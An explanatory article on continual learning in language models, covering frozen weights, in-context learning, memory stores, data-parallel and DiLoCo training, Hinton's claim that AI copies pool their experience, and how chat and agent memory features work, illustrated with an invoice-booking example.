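# Continual learning in deployed language models and the claim that AI copies pool their experience

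## When does a language model learn, and when does it only use what it knows?

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep improving from new experience without losing the abilities it already had. People do this all their lives, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly do not, at least in the everyday sense of learning. They learn an enormous amount before release, and developers then ship them in a fixed state. Whether a lesson from one conversation lasts or reaches other users depends on how developers train and run these systems.

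### Weights, training and copies

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The weights determine the model's behaviour. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

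Training is the process that changes the weights. The developer runs an example through the network, measures the error, and calculates how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. That set of numbers is the gradient, and the update is one line:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

If a weight is 0.80, its gradient is 0.5, and the step size is 0.01, one training step changes the weight to 0.795. Training repeats this step for all the weights over a vast number of examples, so a single example usually changes the network very little.

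Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting model can continue a text but, as Anthropic's *Glossary* notes, it is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Fine-tuning trains it further on a narrower set of data, such as model answers or documents from one field. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the actions that earn a high reward more likely. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. All of these stages change the model's weights. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are versions of the weights that it can test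 and perhaps release.

After releasing a model, a company loads the same weights onto many machines to serve many people at once. Each running session is a copy of the model, also called an instance. The copies differ in the text they are working with: the instructions, any uploaded documents, and the conversation so far. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the material the model trained on.

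### From training to release and back again

The usual life of a commercial model is a cycle, and the weights change in only part of it.

| Step | What the developer does | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Pretrains, fine-tunes, applies reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Freeze | Chooses a checkpoint and stops updating it | No |
| Test | Measures that checkpoint's abilities and safety | No |
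| Release | Serves copies of it to users | No |
| Collect data | Stores conversations and ratings, where its terms allow | No |
| Train the next version | Trains again, partly on the new data | Yes, but only in the new version |

Testing relies on freezing, because a test result describes the product only if users get the same weights that the testers had. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the cycle with an imaginary coding assistant. Its users work with one frozen model for months. The developer then gathers their feedback, trains a second version, tests it and releases it, so users aren't talking to the model while it is learning.

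According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never updates the weights behind an existing model ID (the name programmers use to call a model), and an improved version gets a new ID. Behaviour can still shift a little under the same ID, because the company may change the software around the model, such as its safety filters. Some older models also have a short alias that points to the newest snapshot, so a programmer who uses the alias can receive different weights without asking for them. The guarantee covers only model IDs, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative complains that the public learns little about how often developers update models in general.

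Developers often build a new version by fine-tuning an existing model, so they don't have to repeat all of pretraining. In *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke guesses that OpenAI constantly trains its models in the background and releases some of the checkpoints as new versions. Even if he is right, the copy a user talks to doesn't change after its release.

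### What happens to one correction

Suppose a company records equipment under $5,000 as an immediate expense and anything more expensive as an asset, whose cost it spreads over several years. An accountant gives a model the company's rulebook and an invoice for ten laptops at $1,200 each. The model compares the $12,000 total with the threshold and records the laptops as an asset. The accountant replies that the company applies the threshold to each item, so the laptops are all expenses.

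The correction stays in the context window for the rest of that session, so when the accountant uploads an invoice for forty chairs at $250 each, the model will probably treat them correctly. This is in-context learning, in which text in the context window improves the model's performance without changing its weights. The improvement can be large, but it lasts only as long as that text stays in the context window.

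The next morning the accountant opens a new session and uploads the same rulebook and laptop invoice. The weights and the input are the same, so the model is just as likely to make the same mistake. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes this standard picture, in which every copy of a frozen model has the same probability distribution over outputs for a given input, regardless of the user or the date. The model may get the laptops right this time, but only by luck, because the software picks words partly at random.

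The exception is a correction that a person or program has written down. Several products now keep notes between sessions, and users can also keep a file. Anthropic documents one such file for its coding agent Claude Code, which loads it into context. The file can belong to one user, a project or a whole organisation. A line such as "apply the $5,000 threshold per item" would probably stop the error in every session that loads the file.

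A colleague in the same office benefits from the note only if it is stored somewhere shared. Otherwise, the colleague has to make the same correction again. An accountant at a different company gets nothing from the note in either case. In this example that is better, because the other company may apply a different threshold to the invoice total, in which case the correction would be wrong there.

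The correction can reach the next model version only if the developer is allowed to train on the conversation, and conversations from office work are usually excluded by default. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on individuals' chats unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* describes a similar rule for commercial customers, with exceptions for those who opt in or send feedback on an answer. So if the accountant's firm has a business account, the correction will most likely never enter training.

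If it does, the conversation will slightly shift a great many of the new model's weights, mixed with the effects of everything else in the training run, and one transcript may leave no visible trace. The model will not hold a record of the conversation that it can retrieve. Anthropic notes that trained models do not draw on their original training data. Even deliberate training on a fact has uneven results. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models from Qwen3, a family of openly available models, on twenty facts in sequence. The paper reports that a model recites a newly trained fact easily but uses it less easily, and that varied examples help more than strict repetition. A new version might therefore be able to quote the per-item rule but still misbook the laptops.

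Removing a correction from a model is no simpler than adding one. A customer who changes the privacy setting on a personal account can stop future use of old chats, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says the data stays in models already trained on it.

### Three meanings of "learning"

The accountant's correction changed the context during the session. A written note would have changed a store outside the model, and a later training run might have changed the weights. Writers call all three learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat them as levels of continual learning, according to whether the system adapts in its context window, in an external store or in its own parameters (for a language model, chiefly its weights).

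One formula can hold the lasting kinds. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a set of workplace tasks for testing AI agents, writes the learner as a pair: its weights θ and its stored state s, which covers notes, saved procedures and the like. *Continual Learning Exam* then describes each round of learning from experience e as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

where U is whatever procedure does the updating. When the weights are frozen, θ stays the same and only s moves. The accountant's line in a shared file is exactly this case.

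*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), compares the places a system can store a lesson. Weights take the most resources to change but give the most stable recall. Notes are easy to write and easy for a person to read, but the system has to find the right one each time. Text in the context window is the quickest to use and the first to be lost. If the accountant was wrong about the rule, anyone can delete the note, but nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a single bad lesson from the weights.

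Hou and colleagues also distinguish learning from thinking for longer. A model that spends more computation on the laptop invoice may well get it right, but the system is unchanged afterwards, and the next invoice takes just as much computation. They count a change as learning after release only if it persists and influences later behaviour. Even a change in the weights can fail this test. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on the same model, including one that adjusts some of the weights while processing an input and resets them before the next.

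### Why writers on continual learning talk past each other

Researchers first studied continual learning in networks that trained on one task after another. In this classical setting, the aim at each stage is to keep the total error low across every task so far, although most of the old data is no longer available. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when it trains on new material. Hou and colleagues find that this work assumes learning happens in a training stage before release, changes the weights, and uses gradients on outside data. The accountant's working day involves no learning of this kind.

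*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* argues that avoiding forgetting is only part of the problem, and defines continual learning as "increasing competence as the world changes". If the company raises the threshold in its accounting rule to $10,000 next year, a model that perfectly preserves the old figure will be wrong. The paper calls this failure "catastrophic memorizing".

There is sharper disagreement about whether using notes counts as continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* counts it, and every system in its main test ran with frozen weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative excludes it because a model that looks up an old chat is reading, and its weights don't change. Goedecke also excludes it, and compares the notes to the tattoos of the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories. If shown the accountant's shared file and a month of correct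 invoices, these authors could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it had learned continually.

Writers also disagree about whether new versions of a model count as continual learning. Goedecke allows that a developer who keeps training in the background is doing continual learning "in one sense". Pacchiardi and colleagues count notes but not new releases, because a release is a one-off act by the developer and they are interested in systems that adapt by themselves. The essay *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* likewise excludes a hypothetical developer that uses records of successful work to train a new model every month. So a forecast that continual learning is a year away and a reply that it arrived some time ago may not contradict each other, because they may define the term differently.

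Human learning probably encourages people to confuse a model's use of information in its context with lasting learning. Andrew Lampinen observes in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that natural intelligence has no hard boundary between picking something up in the moment and retaining it for years, while language models have an artificial one between context and weights. An employee who understands a correction in the morning has usually begun to retain it by lunchtime, and English uses "learn" for both.

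Some of the disagreement goes beyond definitions. In an exchange on the forum LessWrong about the post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, one participant points out that a model can leave itself notes on where to look the next time a similar bug turns up. The other replies that this is inadequate for "real" continual learning, because a language model's understanding has to be in its weights. This claim is about what text in a context window can and cannot do, so experiments can test it.

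## What is the claim that AI copies pool their experience, and when is it true?

The accountant who corrected the laptop invoice needed a shared file to get that correction to a colleague. This fits badly with the popular claim that whatever one copy of an AI system learns, all the other copies know too. The claim is older than today's language models, and different people have had quite different mechanisms in mind when making it. Developers do use one of those mechanisms, but they use it to train models before releasing them to customers.

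### From imaginary minds to chatbots

Early versions of the claim were about hypothetical minds, either uploads (human minds running as software) or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as a person. A copy of such a mind would start out with everything the original knew, but it was less clear whether copies could share anything they learned later. According to Sotala and Valpola (2012), earlier work mostly assumed that copied uploads would stay separate, with "no special means of sharing new information with each other".

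Sotala (2012) was more hopeful in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. Sotala argued that if a digital mind could pack a skill into a self-contained module, it could share the module with every other mind as soon as it had mastered the skill. Copies would also misunderstand each other less than people do, because they would attach much the same concepts to the same words. Sotala added that both advantages shrink if digital minds turn out to be hard to understand and modify. Language models are hard to modify in this way because a skill usually depends on many weights at once, and developers have no general method for extracting it from one model and adding it to another.

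The version of the claim closest to the popular one is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a list of advantages reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of one program that synchronise their databases from time to time, so that each copy knows everything any of them learned "during the previous hour". He adds that minds can swap memories directly only if they store them in a standard format, so this would not work between just any two machine intelligences, and it would not work for the first uploads at all. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, includes the limit in its summary: digital minds could share memories "at least for some forms of AI".

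Both authors wrote about what digital minds *could* do, but Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the claim about existing systems. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the BBC that many copies of the same weights can learn separately and share their knowledge instantly (*AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*). He compared them to 10,000 people among whom "whenever one person learnt something, everybody automatically knew it". He has maintained the claim since. The abstract of his University of Bristol *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* and a clip in the University of Manitoba's *Are we designing AI to serve us—or replace us?* (2026) both put the advantage over people at "millions of times".

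The comparison with 10,000 people leaves out when the sharing happens. It makes most sense as a remark about training, because Hinton went on to tell the BBC that sharing is how chatbots come to know so much more than any one person, which is an explanation of how they got their knowledge. Someone who uses a chatbot will probably imagine instead that a lesson from one conversation turns up in the thousands of others going on at that moment.

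Hinton described the mechanism most fully on the Big Technology Podcast, in a passage that CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* transcribes. Many copies of one model run on different hardware, and each processes different data. Each copy computes how its own weights should change to learn from that data. The copies then share these changes, and every copy applies the average. He says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits.

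This works only if the copies are identical. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton contrasts digital models with analog machines that, like brains, exploit the quirks of their own hardware. What an analog machine learns is useless on other hardware, so a younger machine can acquire it only by imitating the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". But a given weight does the same job in every copy of a digital model, so the copies have the standard format that Bostrom said memory sharing would need.

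The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied the idea to office work in *What fully automated firms will look like*, published in January 2025. He imagines "mega-Sundar", a central AI named after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It sends out smaller, specialised copies of itself to do the firm's work and reabsorbs whatever they learn from customers, engineering decisions and the market. Patel compares this with Tesla's driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers. The essay assumes that AGI already exists, and Patel says he is "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

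Patel also writes that Mega-Sundar would not have to rely on averaging, Hinton's mechanism, because it could learn from written summaries, the internal signals of other models, or precise edits to its weights. Patel's firm would need some such alternative because its smaller copies have fewer weights than the central model, so there is no direct way to average the two. The success of averaging in training is therefore only weak evidence that Patel's firm would work. Written summaries already work to some extent, but precise edits that encode a whole job's worth of insight are still a hope.

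### Four conditions

Whatever the mechanism, Hinton's comparison with 10,000 people holds for a group of AI copies only if four things are true:

1. Each copy changes through its own experience.
2. The changes can be combined without much loss.
3. The result reaches every copy quickly.
4. What was learned is useful to the others.

The accountant's correction shows how each can fail. The model's weights were fixed, so there was nothing to combine. Had the weights changed, the developer would have needed a way to merge that change with changes from many other sessions, some of them about other firms' rules. If the merged version had come out a year later as part of a new model, the accountant's colleague would have booked invoices wrongly for that year. Even a perfect, instant transfer would have done harm at a firm with a different rule.

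Bostrom's synchronised databases easily solve the problem of combination, because a program can copy a record without altering it. He leaves open how much a copy gains from a record of something another copy learned by doing.

### How training averages what the copies learn

Training meets the first three conditions, and in its standard form it combines the changes with no loss at all. Developers call the method data-parallel training. They load the same weights onto many groups of chips, so that each group holds one copy, and give every copy a different batch of data. Each copy calculates the gradient for its own batch. The copies then exchange gradients, and all of them apply the same update:

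w ← w − η(1/N)Σgᵢ

Here w stands for the weights, η for the step size, N for the number of copies and gᵢ for the gradient of copy i. A single learner with all the data would make exactly this update, and the proof takes two lines. Write Lᵢ(w) for the error of copy i on its own batch:

The average error over all the data is L(w) = (1/N)ΣLᵢ(w). The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so ∇L(w) = (1/N)Σgᵢ.

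The shared update is therefore w ← w − η∇L(w), an ordinary training step on the combined data. This holds if the batches are the same size and all copies start the step from the same weights. Apart from small rounding errors, the result is the same whether one machine processes all the data or 10,000 machines split it.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, w = 1, and two copies of it receive different data. The best value of w is 3 for copy A's data and 5 for copy B's. If the best value for a copy's data is a, the copy's error is (w − a)²/2 and its gradient is w − a. The step size is 0.1.

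| | Copy A | Copy B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value the data favour | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Gradient at w = 1 | −2 | −4 | −3 |
| Weight after one step alone | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The shared update gives both copies a new weight of 1 − 0.1 × (−3) = 1.3. They would get the same weight if they each took one step and then averaged the resulting weights, instead of averaging their gradients. Hinton sometimes talks of averaging weights and sometimes of averaging weight changes, which are equivalent for a single step from the same starting point.

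Even here, "everybody automatically knew it" overstates the result. Copy B would have reached 1.4 by itself, but sharing held it back to 1.3. This effect grows with the number of copies. Suppose there are 10,000, and one sees data favouring 5 while the data of the other 9,999 favour the present value of 1. The average gradient is then −4/10,000, and the weight moves from 1 to 1.00004. Every copy gets this change, but it is a ten-thousandth of what the one copy would have learned alone. Developers can partly compensate with larger steps, which large batches allow up to a point. Mostly, though, a lesson is learned in training because many copies encounter it or because the developer shows it many times.

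This dilution is useful because a single example is a poor guide. Hinton explained why in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, using the example of a network that has to recognise birds in photographs. Changing one connection may help with one picture but hurt with many others. Mounk suggested a bird in front of a purple sunset, which could teach the network that purple pictures contain birds, and Hinton agreed. So a change needs to be tested on a few hundred pictures before it is kept. Averaging over many copies has the same effect, because quirks in one copy's data mostly cancel out, while patterns found in every copy's data add up.

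Averaging cannot make a lesson useful to everyone. If the two copies in the example keep training together, the weight settles at 4, which is wrong for both. A large network can often do better by learning when each rule applies, provided its input shows which case it is dealing with. With enough invoices from both firms, each bearing the firm's name, it could learn a separate threshold rule for each firm. Without the names, it could only learn a compromise between the two rules. In training, the fourth condition holds to the extent that the developer has chosen data that can benefit a single general model.

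Hinton's description of copies that "learn separately" is also slightly imprecise for this kind of training. The copies calculate separately, but they all change together, usually within seconds, and are identical again at the end of every step. This makes 10,000 copies more like one learner reading many texts at once than like 10,000 people.

### Many workers and one learner

In reinforcement learning, copies produce much of the data themselves. Developers often divide the labour. Many worker copies attempt tasks, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and a separate learner calculates the update and sends new weights to the workers. A simple form of the update is

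w ← w + η(1/N)Σ(rᵢ − r̄)∇log p(yᵢ)

where yᵢ is attempt i, p(yᵢ) the probability the model gave to that attempt, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the average reward. Suppose eight workers try the same programming task, and two of them write code that passes the tests. Passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, so the average is 0.25. The learner then makes the two successful attempts more likely, each with a factor of 0.75, and the six failures less likely, each with a factor of −0.25. All eight workers receive the new weights, including the six that failed.

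This is probably the closest thing in practice to one copy finding something out and the others knowing it. A worker's weights stay fixed while it works, so it doesn't retain a good trick it finds. It sends a record to the learner, and the next set of weights it receives incorporates that trick along with those the other workers found. The learner doesn't have to wait for every worker. Many systems let workers continue with slightly old weights, and the learner corrects for the difference by comparing how likely each attempt was under the old and new weights. This correction becomes unreliable if the workers fall too far behind.

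AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, is a strong example of copies pooling their experience. As Hinton explained to Mounk, the program plays against itself. One of its networks proposes a move, and the program explores what would follow. If the move keeps leading to defeat, training makes the network less likely to propose it. DeepMind used thousands of chips to play games and far fewer to train the network, so one lost game could very slightly improve the play of every later copy. But chess has clear rules and a definite result, which makes it what Hinton calls a "closed world". An accountant's work has no final score, so it is much harder to tell which of a copy's attempts the others should learn from.

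### Averaging less often

In data-parallel training, every copy sends a number for every weight at every step, which requires very fast connections between the chips. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that lets the copies communicate less often. Each copy takes several hundred steps on its own share of the data. The copies then average the changes in their weights, and a second update rule applies that average to the shared weights, with some momentum from earlier rounds. All copies start the next round from the updated weights. In the team's experiment, eight copies did as well as fully synchronous training while communicating 500 times less.

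Later versions reduced the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends the weights a portion at a time, lets training continue during the transfer and rounds off the numbers. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents.

DiLoCo matches Hinton's words better than standard training does, because its copies differ from one another for a few hundred steps. But the two-line proof no longer applies. Averaging still works in the one-weight example. After ten separate steps, copy A is at about 2.30 and copy B at about 3.61, and their average of 2.95 is where a single learner would be. This depends on the two error curves being equally steep. If copy B's error were (w − 5)², twice as steep as before, the best single value for both sets of data would be about 4.33. Copies that trained separately until they stopped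 moving would still end at 3 and 5, which average to 4.

Frequent averaging keeps this loss small because it returns the copies to a common starting point before they drift far apart. DiLoCo's results suggest that language models in pretraining can go several hundred steps between averages without drifting too far, at least when a developer has planned the whole run and divided the data among the copies. Versions of a model that have spent months on different companies' work would have drifted much further apart, so averaging them would be riskier.

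### A trillion bits against a hundred

Hinton supports his claim by comparing bandwidth. People share knowledge through sentences, and according to a summary of one of his talks in TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a sentence carries only about 100 bits, while copies that share weights can exchange trillions. The figures vary from talk to talk. In one summarised by Stellar Moments, the copies share a billion bits, which makes them ten million times better than people at sharing knowledge. A trillion bits would make them ten billion times better.

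These numbers are reasonable as measures of traffic. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so 100 bits is about right for a 100-letter sentence. A model with a trillion weights that sends each gradient as a 16-bit number sends 16 trillion bits per step.

The amount of data that copies exchange is a poor measure of how much they learn. The number of values in a gradient depends on the size of the model, not on the content of the data, so a copy that has read one sentence sends as many numbers as a copy that has read a thousand. If all 10,000 copies read the same sentence, they would exchange as many bits as usual but learn no more than one copy reading it alone.

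A gradient also can't give the other copies more information than the data it was calculated from. A copy calculates its gradient from its own batch and the shared weights, which the other copies already have, so they could calculate the same gradient if it sent them the batch instead. A batch of 1,000 sentences holds about 100,000 bits by Hinton's measure, so the 16 trillion bits of gradient take up 160 million times as much space as the information in the batch. The same argument applies in reinforcement learning, where the batch includes the copy's own attempts and their scores. DiLoCo is practical evidence for it, because cutting the traffic 500-fold would have ruined the model if most of that traffic had carried separate pieces of knowledge.

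Hinton's own figures support this. At a trillion bits per step, each copy would send 10¹⁷ bits over a run of 100,000 steps. Yet he told Mounk that the largest models store trillions of bits of knowledge in about a trillion connections, which is tens of thousands of times less. In the same interview he said that these models train on trillions of examples, while a person lives for about two billion seconds and has perhaps a few billion experiences. That ratio of about a thousand is close to his estimate that chatbots know "thousands of times" more than any one person, and far below a ratio of ten billion, so the models' greater knowledge comes from the amount they have read.

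The exchange does save time. If 10,000 copies train together for 100 days, a single copy would need about 2,700 years to process the same data. People have nothing comparable. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one participant argues that adding scientists to a field brings little progress, because attention in the field is limited and its members cannot read most of what the others publish. Copies in training avoid this limit because each gets the effect of the others' reading without having to read the same material.

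A hundred bits can also be more useful than the comparison suggests. The short sentence "Apply the threshold per item" would correct every future invoice for a colleague who already knows bookkeeping. Patel similarly suggests in a footnote to his essay that firms run by AI might want their copies to keep communicating in discrete tokens, even when they could send each other far more information, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into insight.

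## What does a deployed model keep from the work it does?

In today's products, written text is nearly all that a model keeps from its work, and an instruction like "Apply the threshold per item" is short enough to write down. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer several kinds of memory, all of which leave the model's weights unchanged. Software saves text in a memory store, a collection of notes or records outside the model, and later puts some of it into the context window.

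A company can keep far more from its models' work than the models do. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would retain all traffic on models of that class for 30 days to detect misuse. It said it would not train on this traffic, so Claude does not learn from it.

| Kind of memory | What it holds | Who can read it | When it returns to the context | How it disappears |
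|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat memory | Facts and preferences from a user's chats | That user and their sessions | When it seems relevant | The user deletes it, or newer information replaces it |
| Project file | Instructions that people wrote | Everyone on the project | At the start of a session | Someone edits or deletes it |
| Agent's notes | Corrections, progress, useful facts | Sessions with access to the same folder | When the agent opens them, or partly at the start | The agent or a person overwrites or deletes them |
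| Session summary | A short account of the session so far | The same session | At once, in place of the full text | The session ends, or a later summary drops details |
| Reorganised memory | A tidied version of older notes and chats | Whoever could read a store of that kind | As for chat memory or notes | The next reorganisation replaces it |

### Chat memory

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. ChatGPT usually added to the list only on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and entries became outdated. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, added in April 2025, that reads a user's past chats and selects what to keep. OpenAI calls this process dreaming and released a much stronger version in June 2026. After the trip, the new version should change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July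 2026", so that ChatGPT stops suggesting restaurants there. In OpenAI's own tests, factual recall was 82.8%, up from 67.9% in 2025, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

ChatGPT searches a user's history only when memories are likely to help with a reply. Users can read a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may omit some details, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The same fact may be in a saved memory, the original chat, an uploaded file and a connected email account, and a user who wants ChatGPT to forget it has to deal with each one. The option "Don't mention this again" does not delete the source. A temporary chat can use existing memories if the user wants, but it never adds to them.

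Anthropic's chat app saves memories as separate topics during a conversation. Anthropic says that if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation already has the new date. This memory is on by default for individual users. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* lists things that Claude never stores, such as government ID numbers and immigration status.

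Anthropic has described each project's memory in the app as separate from all other chats, but it has also said that chats outside a project can draw on that project's memory unless the user turns off a setting. Anyone who keeps a client's affairs in a project should probably check that setting before assuming that the information stays there.

### An agent's note, from one session to the next

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as file access and web search. Anthropic offers developers a memory tool that lets an agent send requests to create, read, edit or delete files. The developer's program carries out each request, so the developer decides where the files are stored and who else can see them.

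Suppose the accountant's firm sets up an invoice agent this way. The sequence of calls in Anthropic's *Memory tool* would run like this:

1. The first session starts, and the agent asks to see its memory folder. The firm's program replies that the folder is empty.
2. The agent records the ten laptops as an asset, and the accountant corrects it.
3. The agent asks the program to create a file called "invoice rules" containing the line "The $5,000 threshold applies per item." The program saves the file on the firm's computer.
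4. The session ends. The conversation is no longer in any context window, and the weights are the same as before. The file is still on the disk.
5. The next morning a new session starts. The agent asks to see the folder, and the program sends back a list of file names and sizes.
6. The agent asks for "invoice rules". The program sends the text, which enters the context window.
7. The agent reads the laptop invoice and records the laptops as expenses.

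A poor note at step 3 would undo much of this. If the agent had written "laptops are expenses", it would get the laptops right the next day but might still get the forty chairs wrong. It might also write nothing, or skip the file at step 6 because the name looked irrelevant. Anthropic tries to prevent some of these failures by automatically adding an instruction to check the folder before doing anything else. The instruction also includes the words "ASSUME INTERRUPTION" and a warning that the context window could reset at any moment.

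In a hosted service called Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the agents and can keep the files itself. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a memory store appears to the agent as a folder. A short message gives the agent the folder's location and purpose, but the agent has to open a file to see what it contains. A session can use up to eight stores, each with room for 10,000 memories. When a store is full, the agent can edit existing memories but can't add new ones.

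Several sessions can use one store at the same time, so each can read the others' notes while it is still working. This resembles Bostrom's picture of copies that synchronise their databases. But a session that checked the store an hour ago may not check it again, so it can miss notes added since then.

Bad notes are fairly easy to fix. Managed Agents keeps old versions of a note for at least 30 days, even after someone deletes the note. A developer can see which session wrote each version and restore earlier text.

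Claude Code loads a project file that people write, and it also keeps notes that Claude writes for itself. These notes record the user's role and preferences, corrections, current work and where to look things up. They leave out anything Claude could work out again from the code. Anthropic explains that the notes stay on one machine, so a colleague gets the project file but not the notes. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index to the notes, whichever comes first. Index entries past that limit stay on the disk but aren't loaded at the start. Claude opens the detailed notes only when it needs them.

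Even a note that reaches the context may not change what Claude does. Anthropic recommends keeping project files under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less reliably. If two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. The note also leaves the weights unchanged, so it has to override Claude's default behaviour again in every session.

### What a summary leaves out

Long sessions lose detail before they end. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the model can write a summary and continue from that instead of the full text, which developers call compaction. In the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Compaction*, this began by default at 150,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Under the default prompt, the model should include anything that would help it continue, such as "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", so it has to predict what it will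 need.

Suppose the invoice agent has worked through 60 of 300 invoices when it reaches the limit.

| What happened in the first 60 invoices | What the summary contains | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant explained that the threshold applies per item | The rule | The agent applies it correctly |
| The accountant added that a computer and monitor sold as a set count as one item | Nothing | The agent expenses a $4,200 computer and its $1,100 monitor, although the $5,300 set is an asset |
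| The agent found two different totals on invoice 23 and chose the larger | "Invoices 1–60 done" | The agent can't explain the figure when someone asks |

The exception came up once among thousands of lines of prices and addresses, so it was easy to leave out. After the summary, the agent has no sign that anything is missing. If it later summarises the session again, the new summary can include only what was in the first one and what has happened since.

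Files partly protect against this. Anthropic says that after a summary, Claude Code rereads the session's most recently modified files, up to five. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, Claude gets only its location. Claude Code also reloads the main project file from disk, so any rule written there survives in full. A rule that the accountant only mentioned in conversation is lost if the summary leaves it out.

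Developers have some control over what is lost. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes options to keep the latest messages word for word and to replace the default summarisation prompt. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes another method, which clears old tool results, such as the contents of files the agent has read, without summarising them. A larger context window would postpone the problem but might not solve it, because response quality falls as conversations grow, according to Anthropic.

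Anthropic's summaries are ordinary text, so a developer can read one and notice that the rule about sets is missing. OpenAI's developer service returns an encrypted item instead, which OpenAI describes as "not intended to be human-interpretable". A developer who uses this service can find out what the item leaves out only by watching how the model behaves afterward.

### Dreaming

Over many sessions, the notes a model writes while working accumulate duplicates, contradictions and outdated facts. Anthropic introduced its own feature, also called dreaming, at a developer conference on 6 May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and it was still a research preview in November. It works on the notes of agents that a developer runs, whereas OpenAI's dreaming maintains one user's chat memory.

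In a dream, a model reads one existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store. This takes from minutes to a few hours. The model merges duplicate entries, replaces outdated or contradicted ones with the latest value, and adds patterns it finds in the transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the original store doesn't change, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

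Dreaming comes closer to pooling experience than a shared folder does, because one model reads the transcripts of many copies. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) gives the example of recurring mistakes that no single agent can see. If ten agents each misread one invoice from the same supplier, each has seen only one odd invoice, but a dream over all ten transcripts could produce a warning about that supplier. The preference for the latest value could also do harm. If the most recent correction came from a department with a different threshold, the dream might replace a rule that was right for everyone else.

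Anthropic's launch announcements report large benefits for customers. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, found in its own tests of dreaming that the share of tasks its agents completed rose about sixfold. Since that share can't exceed 100%, the agents must have completed at most about one task in six before. Harvey's agents remembered workarounds for file types and quirks of particular tools. An agent that gets stuck on a file format will fail every task that involves it, so one good note can greatly raise its completion rate. The sixfold rise is therefore a poor guide to what memory would add for an agent that already completes most of its work. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports a 97% cut in first-pass errors at the retailer Rakuten, but it doesn't describe the tasks either.

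### Claude plays Slay the Spire

Anthropic used Slay the Spire, a game in which the player builds a deck of cards while climbing a tower, to test how much a stronger model gains from notes. A player who dies starts again with different cards and enemies, so general lessons about strategy help more than a record of one climb. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported that access to persistent files improved the model's performance three times as much as it improved the performance of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

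This is decent evidence that notes help a stronger model more, at least in this game. Fable 5 may write more useful notes, use them better, or both. It benefited more without any change to its weights, so a developer who switches to a stronger model could get more out of the same memory software.

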